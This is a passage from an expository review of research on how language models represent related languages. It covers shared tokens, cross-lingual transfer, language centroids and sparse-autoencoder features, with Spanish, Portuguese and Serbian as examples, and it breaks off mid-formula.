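The statistics support this explanation without proving it. Accounting for how often each word occurs in Dutch and in English reduced the advantage of false friends to about 1.2 bits, which was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). For cognates, accounting for English frequency alone reduced the advantage from about 1 bit to 0.4. Adding Dutch frequency made no further difference, probably because cognates that are common in one language tend to be common in the other. However, the control words do not occur in the other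 language at all, so frequency in that language is almost the same variable as whether a word exists in both, and a regression cannot fully separate the two.

### Comparison with bilingual readers

People who speak two languages tend to read cognates faster than comparable words that exist in only one of them. This is called cognate facilitation, and studies have not found it in people who speak only one language. The "winter" and "prison" sentences come from a 2014 experiment by Sybrine Bultena, Ton Dijkstra and Janet van Hell, in which Dutch speakers read the cognates faster. False friends give no such advantage. Merit Huisman, who wrote the "brand" and "kogel" sentences for a 2025 master's thesis, found no significant difference in reading times, and some other studies have found that false friends slow readers down.

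Only the model that limited shared vectors to cognates matched both results. That model fits BIA+, a well-known theory of bilingual reading in which cognates have one shared representation in the mind and false friends have two separate ones. But the researchers specified which words were cognates for the model's tokenizer, and a person doesn't get that help. An ordinary tokenizer gives identically spelled words the same token, and for the model trained that way, false friends were easier as well.

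The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the participants read the cognates in their second language and the false friends in their first, where the other language usually has less influence. Huisman might have found an effect with English sentences.

### Practice and shared meaning

The advantage for "brand" shows that a shared token can help a model without any shared meaning. If a model predicts Portuguese "polvo" (octopus) better after additional training on Spanish, where the word means "dust", that does not show that it has connected the two meanings. Better prediction of a cognate does not show that the model has learned that the meanings match either, because the extra practice with the token would help even if it had not.

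A stricter test is whether the model can use a fact in one language after learning it in the other. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tried this with two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. They added invented facts to the training text, for example about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy. They then estimated the effect of those appearances on the model's accuracy in copy A:

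accuracy in A = *α* + *β*_A *N*_A + *β*_B *N*_B.

*N*_A and *N*_B are how many times the fact appeared in copies A and B, and *α* is the accuracy when it appeared in neither. The transfer score is 100 × *β*_B / *β*_A. It would be 100% if reading a fact in copy B helped as much as reading it in copy A, and 0% if reading it in copy B did not help at all.

With no shared tokens, the score was −2.6%, which is zero within the margin of error. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens raised it to 60%. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave a score of 67% when the shared tokens were frequent enough to cover 69% of the text, but 52% when they covered 47%.

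Gaber and colleagues then gave both copies the same set of numbers, but scrambled them so that each number stood for a different token in each copy. The score went back to −2.6%. In a similar test with real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English translation, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the score for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6%. A shuffled dictionary, which paired Arabic words with the wrong translations, raised it only to 3.0%.

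This seems to conflict with the finding that English and Spanish transferred well through low-similarity tokens. But scrambling destroys every match in meaning, while the low-similarity set probably still contained some good matches, and a few may be enough. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether models could carry over the rule that a verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". They also used two copies of English, and only the first contained sentences that reveal the rule. Those sentences improved accuracy in the second copy by 5.5 percentage points when the copies shared all their tokens, by 5.8 when they shared only 1,000, and by 0.8 when they shared none.

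The tasks also differ. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a general skill, and a model might transfer it with a rougher correspondence between the languages than it needs to transfer a particular fact. Spanish and Portuguese share thousands of cognates that could provide good matches, so conditions for both kinds of transfer are better than for any pair of real languages that Kallini and colleagues or Gaber and colleagues tested.

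### Larger models and closer languages

The older BERT experiments are direct evidence that a model can connect two languages without shared tokens, and none of the results above show otherwise. With no overlap, K and colleagues got 70.9% on XNLI in Spanish, while Kallini and colleagues got 42.67%. Word order cannot explain the gap, because both used English and Spanish. An obvious possible explanation is the type of model, since BERT fills in hidden words and Kallini and colleagues' model predicts from left to right, but neither team tested the other's type.

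The mix of languages in the training data may also matter. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained left-to-right models on two copies of English with no shared tokens. When each copy supplied half of the data, the model predicted text worse than one trained on a single copy. When one copy supplied 90%, the model predicted the rarer copy as well as a model trained only on that copy with twice as much data, and the vectors of corresponding tokens became more alike. Many large models train mostly on English, so experiments with equal amounts of two languages could underestimate what those models can do without shared tokens. However, imbalance helped much less with English and French, and Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that it brought the two languages' representations closer together.

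Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Gaber and colleagues repeated their test of two English copies with a model of 7 billion parameters, more than 80 times the size of Kallini and colleagues' models, and the transfer score was still about zero. They raised a smaller model's score to 72% by replacing some words in 60% of the documents with their counterparts from the other copy, which put both kinds of token in the same context. Mixed-language text and translations in real training data may provide similar links, although the same treatment did little for English and Arabic. Large models can still represent some meanings in common across languages whose ordinary words share almost no tokens, since Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for both English and Chinese.

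A further limitation is that the experiments with left-to-right models all include English, and none pairs it with a language as close to it as Spanish is to Portuguese. A closer pair gives a model more similar contexts to learn from, which should make it easier to separate false friends and to connect words such as "ventana" and "janela" without a common token. False friends can also appear in similar sentences more often, since Spanish and Portuguese use much the same grammar around them. Serbian, which people write in two scripts, offers a natural version of the two-copies experiment. For Spanish and Portuguese, the most direct test would be to renumber the Portuguese tokens as Kallini and colleagues did, train a model without any token overlap, and see whether "biblioteca" still has similar hidden states in the two languages.

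## How far a model keeps Spanish and Portuguese apart

Researchers who find that "biblioteca" has similar hidden states in Spanish and Portuguese can conclude little from this without knowing how similar hidden states in the two languages are in general. A model could separate the languages so strongly that even exact translations have different hidden states, or so weakly that any two sentences have similar ones. Researchers therefore measure language identity, the information in a hidden state about the text's language.

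### Centroids, distances and classifiers

The simplest measure starts with an average. An investigator runs *N* Spanish sentences through the model and records one vector *h* for each at a given layer, usually by averaging the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. The mean of these vectors is the Spanish centroid:

*μ*_ES = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_N) / *N*.

The Portuguese centroid comes from Portuguese sentences in the same way. To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them,

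cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. If a sentence's distance from the Portuguese centroid is smaller than its distance from the Spanish one, the measure assigns it to Portuguese.

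The two sets of sentences should be translations of each other. If the Spanish texts were about football and the Portuguese ones about law, the gap between the centroids would partly reflect topic. Even with translations, each centroid reflects the texts' average content as well as their language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which uses language vectors to steer a model's output language, removes that content by subtracting the average over all languages from each centroid.

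A trained classifier can detect a small but consistent difference that barely affects cosine similarity, because it learns from labelled sentences how to weight the numbers in a hidden state. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour search to the first, middle and last layers of Qwen-2.5. The search assigns a sentence the language of the most similar labelled examples. If the linear classifier succeeds, a simple shift of the hidden state might be enough to change the language.

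### Same language and same content at once

Clustering by language does not rule out shared meaning. To see why, it helps to split a hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *μ* + *s* + *r*.

Here *μ* is the centroid of the sentence's language, *s* is the content the sentence shares with its translations, and *r* is the remainder. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this split with a fourth part for information from images in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*. They estimate *s* from translated texts by looking for variation that occurs in all the languages together.

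Suppose each hidden state in a model had only four numbers. The first two depend on the language, the third depends on the content, and the fourth holds whatever is left.

| Sentence about | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| dinner | (6, 2, 2, 1) | (2, 6, 2, −1) |
| an election | (6, 2, −2, −1) | (2, 6, −2, 1) |

The Spanish centroid is (6, 2, 0, 0) and the Portuguese one is (2, 6, 0, 0). The Spanish dinner sentence has a cosine of 0.94 with the Spanish centroid and 0.57 with the Portuguese one, so it clusters with Spanish, as does the Spanish election sentence. The dinner sentence is also more similar to the Spanish election sentence (0.78) than to its Portuguese translation (0.60).

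Subtracting each language's centroid reverses this. The dinner sentences become (0, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6, while the Spanish dinner sentence and the Portuguese election sentence have a cosine of −0.6. The vectors already contained the shared content before the subtraction. A search among the Portuguese sentences alone would have found the right translation, because the Spanish dinner sentence's cosine with the Portuguese election sentence was only 0.47.

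Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used 4,146 image descriptions in English and ten other languages, computed centroids from about half of them and tested on the rest. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the English descriptions in layers 14 to 27 of InternVL3.5-14B, a model that handles images and text.

| Language | Same description, original | Different description, original | Same description, centroids removed | Different description, centroids removed |
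|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Portuguese | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Unrelated descriptions will score close to 0 whatever the model has learned, because once the vectors of each language average to zero, the products of all possible pairs across two languages must also average to zero. The evidence for shared content is in the third column, since translations would also score close to 0 if they had nothing in common beyond the centroids. Each translation accompanied the same image, which may explain part of the match. However, Tezuka and Inoue found that translated sentences were also more alike than unrelated ones in text-only models, especially in the middle layers.

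In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) examined 88 languages in XLM-R, a 12-layer model. For each language, they found the directions in which its hidden states varied most. After they subtracted each language's centroid (the mean of its hidden states), these sets of directions were similar across languages. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. Moving hidden states from one language's centroid towards another's made the model predict more words of the second language.

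Chang and colleagues also found that the directions that best separated the languages grouped them loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. Subtracting a separate centroid for Spanish and for Portuguese removes whatever the Romance languages have in common on average. It would not remove a code for DINNER that only Romance languages use, because that code would be active in sentences about dinner and absent from most others.

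### Language identity in every layer

Martins and Dunn used both centroids and a classifier on the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They first took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and measured each sentence's distance from the centroid of each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were nearest to their own language's centroid. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. When they repeated the experiment with transcripts of TED talks, the figure was at least 94.8% for both languages.

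Spanish and Portuguese were usually closer to each other than either was to French. But the distance between them did not shrink steadily towards the middle of the model, contrary to a simple version of the three-stage picture. By the paper's standardised distances, Portuguese sentences were much nearer to the Spanish centroid in layer 13 than in layer 11.

The first experiment can't establish Martins and Dunn's conclusion that information about language dominates information about content in every layer. Each centroid averages over the content of 400,000 sentences, so the test never compares a sentence with a vector of similar content. The four invented sentences above would also score 100%, even though their translations match once the centroids are removed. A fairer test would compare each sentence's similarity to its own translation with its similarity to other sentences in its language.

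Their classification experiment covers 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences for each and a fifth of the data held back for testing. The classifier's macro F1 score (the average F1 across languages) was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. High scores in the first layer are unsurprising, because words such as Portuguese "não" and Spanish "pero" identify the language. More surprisingly, the scores for Spanish and Portuguese rose in the middle layers, Spanish from 0.93 in layer 1 to 0.97 by layer 6, and Portuguese from 0.93 to 0.96 in layers 9 and 10. Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, was harder to identify, with scores of 0.84 to 0.89.

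These scores show that the hidden states contain information about the language, but not that the model uses it there to choose an output language. Qian and Scherrer's results for sister languages illustrate the difference. High scores are also compatible with a shared concept space, because a classifier can identify the language from *μ* even when the content in *s* is the same in both languages. Anyone looking for DINNER should therefore expect the same hidden states to encode language identity, and should subtract it before comparing them.

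### Does the model lean towards Spanish?

The other two experiments test how the model handles text that could belong to either language. Martins and Dunn collected about 70 strings such as "Vi algo importante esta semana" (I saw something important this week), in seven grammatical patterns. Speakers of both languages confirmed that the strings were ambiguous. Martins and Dunn then measured which centroid each string was nearest to and concluded that the model tends to treat ambiguous strings as Spanish.

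The claim rests on layers reported only in the paper's appendix, where Spanish is the most common nearest centroid in layers 4 to 7 and 9 to 14. The results in the main part of the paper do not show this. The nearest centroid was Portuguese for 84.5% of the ambiguous strings in layer 1 and 77.5% in layer 8. In layer 16, it was French for 67.6%, although none of the strings could be French.

The appendix also provides a way to check the measure. Martins and Dunn placed each string after an introductory sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French, and averaged only the string's hidden states. A string that follows a Portuguese introduction is clearly Portuguese, so its average should be nearest to the Portuguese centroid. The last two columns of the table show how often strings were nearest to the expected centroid for each language.

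| Layer | Ambiguous, nearest Portuguese | Ambiguous, nearest Spanish | Ambiguous, nearest French | After Portuguese, nearest Portuguese | After Spanish, nearest Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 100% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 12 | 19.7% | 80.3% | 0% | 100% | 97.2% |
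| 14 | 0% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% | 97.2% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 32.4% | 67.6% | 2.8% | 98.6% |

The measure fails badly in the last three layers. In layer 16, the final layer, 97% of the clearly Portuguese strings were nearest to French. Excluding French would not fix this, because these strings were on average about as far from the Portuguese centroid as from the Spanish one. Results from this layer are therefore not reliable evidence of how the model treats ambiguous strings. One possible cause is that the centroids come from parliamentary speech, which may differ from short, simple strings in ways unrelated to language.

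In eight layers (3 to 8, 12 and 13), the measure was right at least 97% of the time for both languages. Most ambiguous strings were nearest to Spanish in six of those layers, though only by 58% to 42% in layer 7, and nearest to Portuguese in layers 3 and 8. These results support a lean towards Spanish in much of the middle of the model, but not a general preference.

Two of the seven example strings printed in the paper are not ambiguous, because their spelling marks them as Portuguese. "Miguel continua implementando políticas públicas" (Miguel continues to implement public policies) would need "continúa" in Spanish, and "humanitária" in another string has an accent that only Portuguese uses. These spellings should pull the strings towards Portuguese, so they cannot explain the lean towards Spanish and may hide some of it.

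The introductions, which Martins and Dunn call primes, provide a second argument. If the model already represents the strings as Spanish, a Portuguese prime should move them further than a Spanish prime does. The distances in the appendix show this pattern in every layer from the third on. In layer 12, a Portuguese prime brought the strings 1.35 standard deviations closer to the Portuguese centroid, while a Spanish prime brought them 0.28 closer to the Spanish one. In an analysis of the 100 dimensions most informative about language, Portuguese primes caused a concentrated shift in several early and middle layers, and Spanish primes mostly did not.

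However, the printed examples all use the same prime for each language. The Portuguese one, "Comuniquei-o ontem a respeito disso" (I informed him about this yesterday), is formal and twice as long as the Spanish "No hay escapatoria" (there's no way out), so it may have a stronger effect for reasons unrelated to a Spanish lean. Testing many primes that are translations of each other, with centroids from short sentences, would settle the question with fairly little work. Until then, investigators should avoid testing a Portuguese concept with short strings that could be Spanish, because a Spanish feature might fire on them for reasons other than meaning.

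### Language as a direction between words

Researchers can also look for language identity at the model's output. A model has a vector *γ* for each token it can write, and it chooses the next token by comparing the final hidden state with these vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the vectors to study four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

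For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors of translated words:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ [*γ*(word in language 2) − *γ*(word in language 1)].

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes a direction between English and Spanish built the same way from pairs such as "good" and "bueno". If the differences between translations all point in roughly the same direction, *d* represents the change of language.

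Marinov and colleagues compared these directions using the causal inner product,

⟨*a*, *b*⟩_C = *a*ᵀ Σ_γ⁻¹ *b*,

where Σ_γ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of directions in which all tokens vary a lot. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, because the first axis dominates. Their causal inner product is (10 × 10)/100 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, so the adjusted measure treats them as unrelated. The aim is for two concepts to have a product near zero if a change in one would leave the other alone.

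Most pairs of directions with no language in common had products near zero, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Each direction also separated texts in its two languages, though Marinov and colleagues report a weaker separation for Spanish and Portuguese. The direction from Italian to Portuguese helped to separate French from Spanish Wikipedia text. This could reflect family structure, but shared spelling would also explain it, since Spanish and Portuguese have so many words in common.

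This method cannot use words that are identical in both languages. Spanish and Portuguese "biblioteca" have the same tokens, so the difference between their vectors is exactly zero and the pair contributes nothing to the direction. Only words that differ, such as "ventana" and "janela", contribute, and only if each is a single token. The method therefore cannot test whether the model distinguishes the Spanish and Portuguese uses of "biblioteca" or "polvo". Having fewer usable words could also partly explain the weak separation.

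Marinov and colleagues also found that the languages of a family form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners, so three languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. More similar languages lie closer together. Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had proposed that models represent categories such as kinds of animals as simplexes, with the direction for the broader category, animal, at right angles to the differences between the kinds.

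The shape alone is poor evidence of a language family. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same simplexes for categories made of random objects, and for animals in a model with untrained token vectors. After the covariance adjustment, words for joy and sadness were also nearly at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. In a related example from mathematics, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that with the estimation method of Park and colleagues, the vectors of a concept and its broader category were nearly at right angles, but so were those of unrelated concepts.

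Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-zero products can arise by default and put more weight on the exceptions, but these too may reflect surface features. For example, directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, because German capitalizes its nouns. Adding a language direction to the model's final hidden state raised the odds of the matching words but gave the researchers only limited control over the generated text.

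### When the inputs match and the deeper layers do not

The shared starting vectors of words like "biblioteca" might make the deeper layers comparable. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Double Trouble* by comparing separately trained models. They trained 40 small models with the same design and tokenizer, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, such as French, Dutch or Chinese.

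To compare two models, they rotated the vectors of one to fit the other as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 different English concepts and measured each one's position along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. If *x* is the vector of a concept and *u* the direction of a contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is the average of

|*x*_A · *u*_A − *x*_B · *u*_B|

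over the concepts. From this they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point.

The extra disagreement was 0.014 for the input token vectors and 0.386 for the hidden states, even when the researchers fitted the rotation to the hidden states themselves. It was largest in the middle layers, and it remained when the researchers controlled for the amount of English, the total amount of training and the choice of English documents. Learning a second language had therefore changed how the models represented English concepts, but little of this change showed in the input vectors.

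The gap between 0.014 at the input and 0.386 in the hidden states exaggerates the difference in effect, because hidden states have larger values to begin with. English-only models already differed by about 0.13 at the input and 2.7 in the hidden states, so the second language added about 11% and 14% respectively. The effect was also larger in the hidden states when measured by cosines between concepts (0.042 compared with 0.014), but smaller when measured by each concept's 25 nearest neighbours (0.015 compared with 0.029). The peak in the middle layers is better supported, since it remained after Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to the same length.

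The results showed no clear pattern by language family or script, though eight languages are too few to rule one out. None of the models was trained on Spanish or Portuguese, and each combination of languages had only one training run. Within a single model, an investigator who wants to align Spanish and Portuguese hidden states should still do so at the layer in question, using one set of words, and then test the alignment on other words. If the first set consists mostly of words spelled the same in both languages, such as "biblioteca", the test set should include pairs that differ, such as "ventana" and "janela".

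## Comparing the features that two languages activate

The cosine between two hidden states combines everything the model has encoded about two sentences into a single number. A Spanish sentence and its Portuguese translation may have similar hidden states because both are about dinner, because both end in a noun, or because both are in a Romance language, and the cosine cannot distinguish these cases. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each hidden state into features, so an investigator can list the features active in each language and compare the lists.

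### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder, the first half of an SAE, computes a score for each feature *i* from the hidden state *h*:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is a list of weights and *c*ᵢ a constant. It sets most of the scores to zero and keeps the rest as the strengths *a*ᵢ. The decoder then computes the sum of directions that approximates *h*:

*ĥ* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

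Training adjusts all of these weights, constants and directions. In the basic version, it minimizes

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The second term also lowers the scores of features that should be active, so newer designs choose the active features differently. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and a top-K SAE keeps the *K* highest scores.

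Suppose *h* = (4, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the weights equal the directions and the constants are zero, the scores are 4, 4 and 5.6. With a threshold of 4.5, only the third feature fires, and the decoder produces 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48). This is close to *h* but leaves an error of (0.64, −0.48). The first two features together would have rebuilt *h* exactly, but with two active features instead of one.

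To compare two sentences, researchers usually take the sets of features that each one activates, *A* and *B*, and calculate their Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

This is the same calculation as for the token-overlap scores for word pairs, but with features instead of tokens. Suppose a Spanish sentence activates features 12, 40, 77, 105 and 310, and its Portuguese translation activates 12, 40, 77, 208 and 450. They share three of seven distinct features, so *J* = 3/7, or 0.43. *J* is lower than the proportion of each sentence's features that also appear in the other, which is 3/5, or 60%. When both sentences activate the same number of features, that proportion equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*).

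Jaccard similarity does not account for how strongly a feature fires, and it gives a feature for full stops the same weight as one for DINNER. A score of 0.43 therefore means little without a baseline score from pairs of unrelated sentences.

### The same Serbian sentence in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other letter by letter. "Dobro jutro" and "Добро јутро" (good morning) are the same words, but a tokenizer gives them different tokens. A researcher can therefore change the tokens while keeping the language and the meaning fixed, which is impossible with Spanish and Portuguese.

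*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used 30 sets of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence appeared in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five Gemma models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, took the last token's hidden state at three or four layers per model, and compared the active features using SAEs with 65,536 features each. The table gives averages over all models and layers.

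| Comparison | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian original and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Unrelated Serbian and English sentences share neither language nor content, so their similarity of 0.19 probably comes from features that activate on almost any sentence. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts score 0.28, which suggests that some features respond to Serbian in either script. Any similarity above 0.28 has to come from something specific to the sentence.

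The same sentence in the other script scores 0.58, which rules out shared tokens as the main cause, but the score could still come from matching words rather than sentence meaning. The model may have learned which Cyrillic spellings correspond to which Latin ones, possibly from Serbian texts that exist in both scripts, and so represent the words in the same way. Comparing an original with a paraphrase in the other script reduces this problem, because many of the words change too. That comparison scores 0.47, still well above 0.28, though paraphrases usually keep a few of the original words.

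Karne also points out that changing the script lowered the similarity less than paraphrasing did, and concludes that the features depend more on meaning than on written form. This doesn't follow, because changing the script preserves the sentence's words and grammar, while a paraphrase alters both. A model that represented words but not sentence meaning would also show a smaller drop from changing the script than from paraphrasing.

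The largest model separated matching sentences from unrelated ones much more clearly than the smallest did. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had a similarity of 0.50, while unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts had 0.42. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21, so the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.44. For paraphrases in the other script, the similarity was almost the same in both models (0.49 and 0.47), but the gap over unrelated sentences grew from 0.07 to 0.26. Each model has its own SAE, so these gaps are a safer comparison than the raw scores. Anthropic found a similar trend in its own models: the fraction of features that languages had in common was over two times as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

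Thirty sets of sentences is a small sample, and the last token may not represent a sentence well. A sentence ends in the same word in both scripts, but its paraphrase may end in a different one, which could explain some of the difference between 0.58 and 0.47. The experiment included no intervention, so the shared features may have had little effect on what the models wrote. It also did not compare Serbian sentences with their English translations, which would have tested for shared meaning across languages.

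### Adding a related language

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), fills that gap with 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Native speakers checked the machine-written paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones, usually by changing a few words. The smaller study relied on Google Translate and a review by a language model, so some of its Serbian may also have contained errors.

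In Gemma-3-27B, averaged over all layers, the two script versions of a Serbian sentence had a similarity of 0.73, and an English sentence and its paraphrase had 0.63. A Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic, had 0.50. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which differ in language, script and wording, had 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. This is better evidence of shared meaning than the similarity between the Serbian scripts, because English can't be converted into Russian letter by letter. Names and numbers in the sentences may account for part of this similarity, which peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, as the three-stage picture would predict. Llama-3.1-8B had lower scores but the same overall pattern.

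Serbian and Russian are both Slavic languages, so their 0.50 is the closest counterpart here to Spanish and Portuguese. The difference between 0.50 and the 0.39 for English and Russian may not come from relatedness alone, because the Serbian and Russian sentences were direct translations, while the English and Russian ones also differed in wording and script. Comparing English originals with direct Russian translations would have removed the difference in wording.

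Karne then followed individual features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. At layer 53 of 62, these features failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

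Some of the extra failures in Serbian come from how the features were selected, because every feature in the test had already fired on the English and Russian versions. The selection cannot explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, which was small at layer 16 and grew in the later layers. Karne suggests that the models saw less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script during training. Inaccurate labels also explain some of the failures. In a manual check of 60 failures, the labelled concept was at least partly present in the sentence in only 58% of cases, so in the rest the feature must have been responding to something else in the English and Russian versions.

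A DINNER feature found in Spanish could likewise fail to activate on some Portuguese sentences about dinner, even if the model represents their meaning correctly. A more general feature, perhaps one for meals, might activate instead. The problem is probably smaller for Portuguese than for Serbian, because Portuguese is much more common in training text.

### Features for grammar

Grammar is a different kind of test because languages can mark the same property in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and similar properties in 23 languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. They studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for these 23 languages.

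They chose features by their effect on a classifier, not by how often they fired. For each property and language, such as plural number in Spanish, they trained a classifier to detect the property from the middle layer's hidden states. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's score *m*:

effect of feature *i* ≈ (slope of *m* with respect to *a*ᵢ) × (*a*ᵢ′ − *a*ᵢ),

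where *a*ᵢ is the feature's strength in a sentence with the property and *a*ᵢ′ its strength in a comparison sentence without it. If the slope is 0.5 and the strength falls from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Brinkmann and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between the two strengths to make the estimate more accurate, and kept the 32 features with the largest effects for each property and language.

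For some properties, the overlap between languages reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.50, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The sets for different properties overlapped by only 14% on average, so the features shared between languages were not just ones that affect every classifier. The sets for singular number and masculine gender overlapped more, at 41%, probably because a single word form often marks both.

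Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features (set their strengths to zero) and measured how well the classifiers still worked. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama-3-8B lowered the classifiers' average performance to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

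The second result matters more for related languages. Under this definition, a feature that occurs only in Spanish and Portuguese counts as multilingual, so the fall to 61% could have come from features limited to one language family. But the most multilingual quarter, whose features influence the classifiers in many languages, accounted for most of the fall.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested ablation on the same classifiers they had used to choose the features, so some decline was bound to occur. They also noticed that features with a large effect on a classifier did not always have a similar effect on the text the model wrote. In a separate test, they had Llama-3-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature far above or below its natural strength. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, but it did not work for every property.

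The paper gives no separate results for Spanish and Portuguese or any other closely related pair. High overlap between these two would be hard to interpret. Both usually mark the plural with "-s" and the masculine with "-o", so a shared feature could be responding to the letters rather than the grammar. Features that Spanish shares with Hebrew or Turkish are better evidence of a common representation of grammar.

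### Swapping features between languages

If a feature means the same thing in two languages, replacing its strength in one with its strength in the other should change little. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems. They gave the problems to five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

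They trained top-K SAEs on the hidden states from these solutions, with 128 features active at a time. To line up solutions of different lengths, they counted tokens backwards from the end. They then took a hidden state from a solution in one language (the target) and one from the same problem in another language (the donor), and swapped as follows:

1. Encode both hidden states and find the features active in both.
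2. Replace the target's strengths for those features with the donor's.
3. Decode the result, add back the SAE's original rebuilding error, and let the model continue from there.

Suppose the target has strengths of 3 for ADDITION, 1 for PLURAL and 4 for SPANISH TEXT, while the donor has 5 for ADDITION and 2 for GERMAN TEXT. Only ADDITION is active in both, so the target's ADDITION strength changes from 3 to 5 and its other strengths stay the same.

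Bogdanov and Huang measured the effect on the prediction at the end of the solution, just before the answer. If *p*(*t*) is the original probability of token *t* and *q*(*t*) its probability after the swap, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)],

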